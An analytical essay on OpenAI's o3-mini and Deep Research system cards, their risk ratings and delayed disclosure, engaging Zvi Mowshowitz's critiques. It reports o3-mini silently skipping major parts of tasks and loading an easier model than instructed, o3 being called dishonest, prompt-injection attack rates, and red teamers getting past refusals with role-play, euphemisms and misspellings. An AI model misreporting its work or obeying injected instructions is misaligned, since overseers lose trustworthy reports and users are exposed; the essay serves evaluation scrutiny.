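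Another test, PersonQA, which asks factual questions about people, gives mixed evidence. OpenAI compared o3-mini only with smaller models on this test, though Mowshowitz would have liked more comparisons with o1. o3-mini's rates were 21.7% for correct answers and 14.8% for false ones, while o1's own card lists 55% and 20%. If these are shares of all the questions, o3-mini left more than 60% unanswered, which would be surprising for a generally overconfident model. But when it did answer, it was wrong about 40% of the time, against 27% for o1. Mowshowitz's worry about overconfidence was reasonable, but the card doesn't settle it.

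### Persuasive arguments and changed minds

OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for persuasion because its arguments were about as persuasive as human-written ones, though no better than those of the best human writers. The main evidence came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, ask others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view.

OpenAI had its models reply to existing posts. Human judges read each post with either a model's reply or a persuasive human one, and scored the reply from 1 to 5. From 3,000 ratings, OpenAI calculated the chance that a randomly chosen model reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one. That chance was roughly 80–90% for o3-mini, o1 and GPT-4o. OpenAI set the threshold for clearly superhuman persuasion at around 95%.

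Mowshowitz objected that the test doesn't show how often anyone changes their mind. He would have measured that directly and compared it with the rate for human writers, which he assumed was quite low. He was right about the test. The judges rated arguments against someone else's opinion, and OpenAI did not measure whether the judges' own views changed, so a model could win most comparisons and still persuade almost nobody.

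He also suspected that the models were close to the highest score the test allowed, since the arguments are short and readers respond to them unpredictably. The three models' similar scores are consistent with this, though they may just have been about equally persuasive. He was slightly wrong to call the results "head to head" wins, because no judge compared a model's reply with a person's.

In the Deep Research system card, OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, because real influence campaigns also depend on personalisation, wide distribution and repeated exposure. By April, when it published the *o3 and o4 mini system card* (2025), it had stopped tracking persuasion as a category.

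Mowshowitz also thought that o3-mini's results on MakeMePay, a simulated con, might show a general increase in persuasiveness. In this test, one model tries to talk GPT-4o into giving it some of a $100 award. The pre-mitigation version of o3-mini received a payment in 79% of conversations, compared with at most 27% for o1 in its own system card. But it collected only 9% of the available money, and it was persuading another model rather than a person. When people chose between short political messages, they found GPT-4o's more persuasive than o3-mini's. The evidence for a general increase was therefore weak, and Mowshowitz had suggested one only tentatively.

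### Autonomy and the score of zero

Mowshowitz wrote that autonomy was "once again" rated Medium, but OpenAI called o3-mini the first model to reach Medium in that category. OpenAI had rated o1 Low in its system card, the same as o1-preview. Mowshowitz had reported the Low rating himself in December, adding that he would not be surprised if o1 belonged at Medium in more categories. His mistake hid the most important change in the ratings from his readers.

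The tests behind the new rating gave very different results. o3-mini scored 92% on 18 coding problems like those OpenAI gives applicants for research engineer jobs. OpenAI warned that the problems take about an hour, while real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year.

o3-mini's SWE-bench score depended heavily on the scaffold, the software around the model. OpenAI first used Agentless, an open-source scaffold in which the model proposes fixes without tools for editing files or running code. The released o3-mini solved 39% of the tasks this way, compared with 48% for o1. With OpenAI's internal tools, which let the model edit files and debug its work repeatedly, the non-final checkpoint solved 61%. OpenAI gave SWE-bench as the reason for the Medium rating, presumably because of the 61%, since 39% was below o1's score. The checkpoint and scoring method also differed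 slightly between the two runs, but the tools probably account for most of the gap.

In the most realistic test, the model had to reproduce code changes that OpenAI's engineers had made. It received the code from before each change and a description of the task, and hidden tests checked the result. o3-mini scored 0% before and after mitigation. Mowshowitz pointed out that even GPT-4o had done better. He concluded that o3-mini could not meaningfully contribute to this work, and asked whether OpenAI needed a new interview.

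Mowshowitz left out OpenAI's explanation for the zero. OpenAI suspected that the model followed instructions poorly and was confused about how to call its tools. It often tried to call a "bash" tool that did not exist instead of the Python tool it was supposed to use, even after repeated examples and corrections. This led to long conversations that probably hurt its performance further. The failure was a real weakness, because an agent can't do much without its tools. But the zero is very little evidence of whether o3-mini could have written the code with tools it knew how to use.

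This is why OpenAI described its results as lower bounds on what a model can do. A better scaffold or more training might raise a score considerably, so a low score is weak evidence that a model is safe. Mowshowitz had made this point about o1 in December, arguing that safety decisions need an upper bound. He was particularly concerned by METR's estimate that about 70% of o1's failures in its tests were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. He took o3-mini's zero largely at face value, although he could have made the same argument about it.

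The zero also mattered to the rating. OpenAI decided against High because o3-mini did poorly on tests of real-world machine-learning research, including this one. OpenAI also had evidence from other tests. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% when given ten attempts, and o3-mini trailed it by more than ten percentage points. On tasks testing whether a model could acquire resources for itself, o3-mini sometimes passed the automatic grading, but OpenAI checked those runs by hand and found that the model had left out major parts of the work without reporting it. In several runs, it had loaded an easier model than the one it was told to use.

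Medium was probably the right rating for o3-mini. In April, o3 scored 44% on the test of engineers' code changes and o4-mini scored 39%. OpenAI noted that both used tools and followed instructions better than o3-mini, but it still rated neither High. So o3-mini might still have been rated Medium even if it had used its tools properly and matched their scores.

Mowshowitz also asked whether OpenAI was testing the wrong thing in its autonomy tests by evaluating o3-mini by itself, since developers build agents on top of models. Deep Research soon provided some evidence for his concern. According to OpenAI, it scored 30 percentage points higher than o1 on the code-change test even without web access, though it also ran on a stronger model.

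## Was Deep Research released before its safety evidence was public?

Yes, OpenAI launched Deep Research on 2 February 2025, about three weeks before it published the system card on 25 February. In between, anyone who paid $200 a month could use a product that ran on o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released by itself, and the public had no safety results for either. OpenAI maintained that it had tested the product before launch, so the dispute was mainly about when it should have published the results.

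### The missing system card

When Mowshowitz wrote *o3-mini Early Days and the OpenAI AMA*, he did not know which model powered Deep Research. He thought it might be o3-mini, and saw no sign in that model's card that OpenAI had tested the two together, especially for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A day later, in *We're in Deep Research*, he wrote that the model was in fact the full o3. This strengthened his complaint, because o3, unlike o3-mini, had no card, and he had just written that o3 was "not obviously going to stay at Medium risk".

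OpenAI published a system card to show that o3-mini was safe, then two days later launched Deep Research, which was much more capable, without one. Mowshowitz thought Deep Research was probably safe too. "But how would you know?" he asked, since OpenAI had published nothing about red teaming and had not explained the omission. He also wanted OpenAI to use Deep Research in its dangerous-capability tests of every new model, and thought it should have done so for o3-mini.

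Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a similar criticism. He was excited to try the product but sad that it had no system card "or even any brief discussion of red teaming". The score on Humanity's Last Exam had doubled, and he thought o3-mini was already reaching potentially dangerous levels on some capabilities. OpenAI had promised "even more rigorous testing" over the following weeks, and expected to give Plus users access in about a month if the safety checks still met its standards. Brundage couldn't tell whether this meant, for example, that OpenAI had run automated tests but no red teaming yet, or that it planned to stop the deployment if later testing produced a High score. He agreed that releasing a product in stages was valuable, but not that "anything goes" at $200 a month.

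### What OpenAI had promised governments

Mowshowitz considered the launch "strongly against the spirit" of two sets of voluntary commitments that OpenAI had joined. Under the sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include safety evaluations, limitations that affect how people should use the model, effects on fairness and bias, and adversarial test results. The commitments covered only models that were more powerful overall than the industry's best models at the time, such as GPT-4.

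OpenAI and 15 other companies made the second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, they promised to assess the risks of a frontier model or system before deploying it and to report its capabilities and limitations publicly. They also promised to be transparent about how they assessed risks, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

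Neither text sets a deadline for publication, so releasing the system card 23 days after Deep Research did not clearly break the wording of either. OpenAI could also have argued that a Pro-only release was not a "public release" in the White House sense. The Seoul text covers systems as well as models, which leaves less room to treat Deep Research as a mere preview of o3. Mowshowitz's claim about the spirit of the commitments is persuasive. Under the White House text, the reports are meant to help users understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, but Pro subscribers used Deep Research for three weeks without that information.

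### OpenAI's reply, and the line at $200

Mowshowitz asked OpenAI for an explanation and received a formal statement. OpenAI said it had rigorously tested the early o3 model inside Deep Research, put it through its Preparedness Framework and internal reviews, and rated it Medium risk. It said it had also run additional tests to understand the risks of browsing and had added new mitigations. It said it would continue to test the product, closely monitor the limited release, and describe its findings and safeguards in a system card when it extended access to Plus users.

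Mowshowitz also got confirmation that OpenAI tested models under its Preparedness Framework before any release, even a limited one, but believed it had to publish the results only when a new model reached Plus users, free users or developers using its API, which lets them build models into their own software. OpenAI did not think a release to Pro users alone required it to publish them.

Mowshowitz rejected this distinction because anyone could pay the $200, perhaps using a VPN to get around country restrictions, and could open several accounts to get more queries. He did see an important difference between API and chat access. He also had some sympathy for OpenAI, and for the idea that such a slow product with so few queries might be mostly harmless. He had the impression, which he stressed was unconfirmed, that OpenAI had rushed the launch to draw attention away from DeepSeek's r1. If the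 company behaved this way under that much pressure, he expected it to do worse under higher stakes and greater pressure.

A price and a monthly limit reduce the danger from some kinds of misuse but not others. A limit of a hundred queries a month would seriously hinder a propaganda campaign, but not someone who needs a few good answers about a pathogen and is willing to pay for them. A limited release can also help a company find problems before millions of people have access. That is a good reason to delay the wider launch, but it doesn't justify giving the first users access without the results of tests OpenAI had already run.

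OpenAI published the card as promised, on the day Plus subscribers got access (Willison, 2025). In it, OpenAI repeated that it had completed the safety testing, preparedness evaluations and governance reviews before the Pro launch. It added that it had done "further human probing and automated testing for select risks" before the wider release. At least some of the published evidence therefore dates from after the first launch, but OpenAI did not specify which results, so it only partly answered Brundage's question.

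### Did the risk scores jump?

Before the system card came out, Mowshowitz expected Deep Research to show a huge boost on the biological risk tests, because it had produced a "huge boost" on Humanity's Last Exam. He thought whether scores would also rise on the radiological and nuclear tests was an open question. The card did show a large rise, but mostly in hacking.

| Test (% correct, solved or won) | o3-mini | Deep Research without browsing | Deep Research with browsing |
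|---|---|---|---|
| High-school hacking challenges | 61 | 82 | 92 |
| University hacking challenges | 21 | 55 | 91 |
| Professional hacking challenges | 21 | 47 | 70 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 53 | not stated | 55 |
| Correcting faulty laboratory procedures | 23 | 27 | 28 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 61 | 68 | 68 |
| Codeword game (MakeMeSay) | 62 | 24 | not run |

These figures are for the released versions, except o3-mini's 61% on software repair, which came from a slightly earlier checkpoint.

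OpenAI rated Deep Research Medium in all four categories. Three of those ratings matched o3-mini's, but no OpenAI model had reached Medium for cybersecurity before. The company did not think the release posed a significant risk to the general public, because hacking challenges are much easier than real attacks. In a challenge, the player knows that a vulnerability exists, gets a hint about how to approach it, and doesn't have to evade defences. OpenAI planned to build a simulated network to test a whole attack.

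### Browsing contamination

The 70% score on professional challenges overstates the model's hacking skill. OpenAI took the challenges from public competitions, and people who solve these often post explanations online. In some runs, Deep Research found a published solution and copied the hidden text from it instead of breaking in. In less obvious cases, the model might come across a partial solution or the challenge's source code without looking for it, or search for a solution and find only explanations of different challenges, which OpenAI did not count as contamination.

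To estimate the effect, OpenAI removed the runs in which the model had found hints or solutions. It then compared success rates on single attempts, because some challenges no longer had the 12 valid attempts that the main scores required. The browsing model's rate fell from 62.9% to 59.1% on high-school challenges, from 56.8% to 39% on university ones, and from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional ones. These lower rates were within the margin of error of the model's results without browsing. Browsing had helped mostly by giving the model answers to these particular challenges, and such answers would not exist for a new target.

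Discarding runs afterwards is a rougher method than blocking the pages in advance, because the model might have solved some of those challenges unaided. The scores without browsing avoid this problem, and 47% is still more than double o3-mini's 21%, so most of the real improvement came from the underlying model, an early o3, rather than from web access. This supports Mowshowitz's complaint that OpenAI had released o3 by stealth, though he had based his prediction on an exam score that browsing had helped raise.

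Browsing can improve a model's test scores without contaminating the test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave OpenAI 350 virology questions that the model could not find online. OpenAI reported that browsing improved the scores because the model found useful information, as a person with the same question might. Such a gain matters for safety because it would carry over to real use.

### Biology: small gains near a threshold

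Deep Research did only slightly better than o3-mini on most of the biology tests. It scored two points higher on virology and about five points higher on correcting faulty laboratory procedures, where it still trailed the median expert. It scored between 68% and 72% on specialist practical knowledge, compared with 68% for the pre-mitigation o3-mini. It may have improved more on long questions about creating a biological threat. Mowshowitz had noted that o3-mini scored 0% on the ideation stage, while the pre-mitigation version of Deep Research scored above 20% in every category OpenAI reported. The released version reliably refused these questions.

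OpenAI's warning was much stronger than these numbers suggest. Several of its biology tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and it expected them to be able to do so in the near future. In o3-mini's card, 25 days earlier, OpenAI had written that its models did not enable non-experts to create such threats. Both statements can be true, but a reader of the o3-mini card would not have guessed how close OpenAI thought its models were to this capability. Reaching it would have meant a High rating, and the rules at the time did not allow OpenAI to deploy a model rated High after mitigation.

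Biosecurity specialists from Signature Science asked the pre-mitigation model for ideas for novel threats, and found it meaningfully better than o1 at connecting knowledge from different sources. But none of the 31 scenarios they analysed reached High or Critical, and the model could not produce an answer that was both new and technically feasible. A different group of experts concluded, from the evaluations and limited use of the model, that it would not fully enable an average novice. These findings support the Medium rating, but outside biosecurity experts could not examine them until after the product launched.

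### Persuasion, guessing and the new safeguards

In the codeword game, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a particular word without GPT-4o realising the aim. Deep Research won 24% of the time, far less often than o3-mini and less often than GPT-4o itself. In MakeMePay, the simulated con, it received a payment in 36% of conversations. o3-mini's 79% came from its pre-mitigation version, so comparing the two exaggerates the fall. OpenAI ran both games without browsing, and neither measures what a persuader could do with research about a particular person. Still, Mowshowitz's prediction of higher scores does not hold for persuasion.

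His concern about overconfidence looks better. On the ambiguous questions in the BBQ bias test, Deep Research scored 63%, 19 points below o3-mini. OpenAI argued that this did not necessarily mean it stereotyped more than GPT-4o, because a smaller share of its guesses followed the stereotype. But Deep Research guessed far more often. OpenAI's table implies that it gave a stereotyped answer to about 24% of the ambiguous questions, and GPT-4o to about 3%. (OpenAI's text appears to reverse one of the figures in the table, giving 66% as the share of guesses that avoided the stereotype when the table has 34%.)

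Deep Research did much better than o3-mini on factual questions about people, where it could look things up. It got 86% right and gave false answers to 13%, while o3-mini got 22% right and gave false answers to 15%. OpenAI thought Deep Research's real rate of false answers was lower than 13%, because some correct answers were marked wrong by an out-of-date answer key.

The card also supports OpenAI's claim that it had added safeguards for browsing. One risk was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions on a web page so that the model will follow them instead of the user's. Before the safety training, the most successful type of attack in OpenAI's test worked 18.5% of the time, and afterwards none worked more than 2.6%. Some of these tests used only a few dozen samples, and OpenAI expected real attackers to be more sophisticated. OpenAI had also added protections against requests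 for private information. On 55 handwritten prompts, Deep Research followed the privacy policy 96% of the time, compared with 69% for a version without the protections. Other safeguards were less reliable. Red teamers got past some refusals with role-play, euphemisms and deliberate misspellings, and one used Deep Research to find the communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

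### What OpenAI published with later models

OpenAI launched another product without a system card that April, the GPT-4.1 family of models, which outperformed some of its existing models, particularly at programming. AllSides (2025), reproducing a TechCrunch report, quotes a company spokesperson as saying that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". This defence fits the White House commitments better than OpenAI's defence of Deep Research did, because the commitments apply only to models more powerful overall than the existing frontier. It also lets the developer decide which of its own models count as frontier models.

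Two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI released the finished o3 together with o4-mini, and this time it published a card the same day. The card was the first under the second version of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI determined that neither model reached High in any of the framework's three tracked categories. In July, the company published a separate card for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a product that combined Deep Research's abilities with a remote visual browser and a terminal for running code. Giving an agent its own card was close to what Mowshowitz had asked for in February, when he objected that OpenAI was assessing models and then building agents on top of them.

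Hashim points out in *OpenAI's descent into slop* that a California law, SB 53, now requires AI companies to follow their own safety policies, which were previously voluntary commitments.

By November 2026, OpenAI's biology warning had come true. The company rated its GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capabilities and Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, the day it released the models. Outside testers had started three weeks earlier. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. SecureBio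 delivered its final report four days before the release but published its summary only on 2 December.

Mowshowitz still reads OpenAI's system cards closely, but in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that much of a card has to be there "in case something goes wrong" and looks exactly as one would expect, so he tried to skip those parts.

He was fairly optimistic about the honesty of these reports in an August 2026 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. He believed that AI companies want to know about their safety problems and would gain little from hiding them, because users would soon notice. His example was o3, which he called a "lying liar". He argued that if its evaluators had declared it honest, the claim would not have lasted two days. He said a company that tried this would fool about 20 model card readers for a day and then make them angry.

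This argument works better for faults that show up in ordinary use, such as dishonesty, than for biological risk. Mowshowitz said in the same interview that in biology there is little warning between nothing happening and something very bad. If OpenAI had rated Deep Research's biological capabilities too low, Pro subscribers would probably not have discovered the mistake by using it to shop or review literature.
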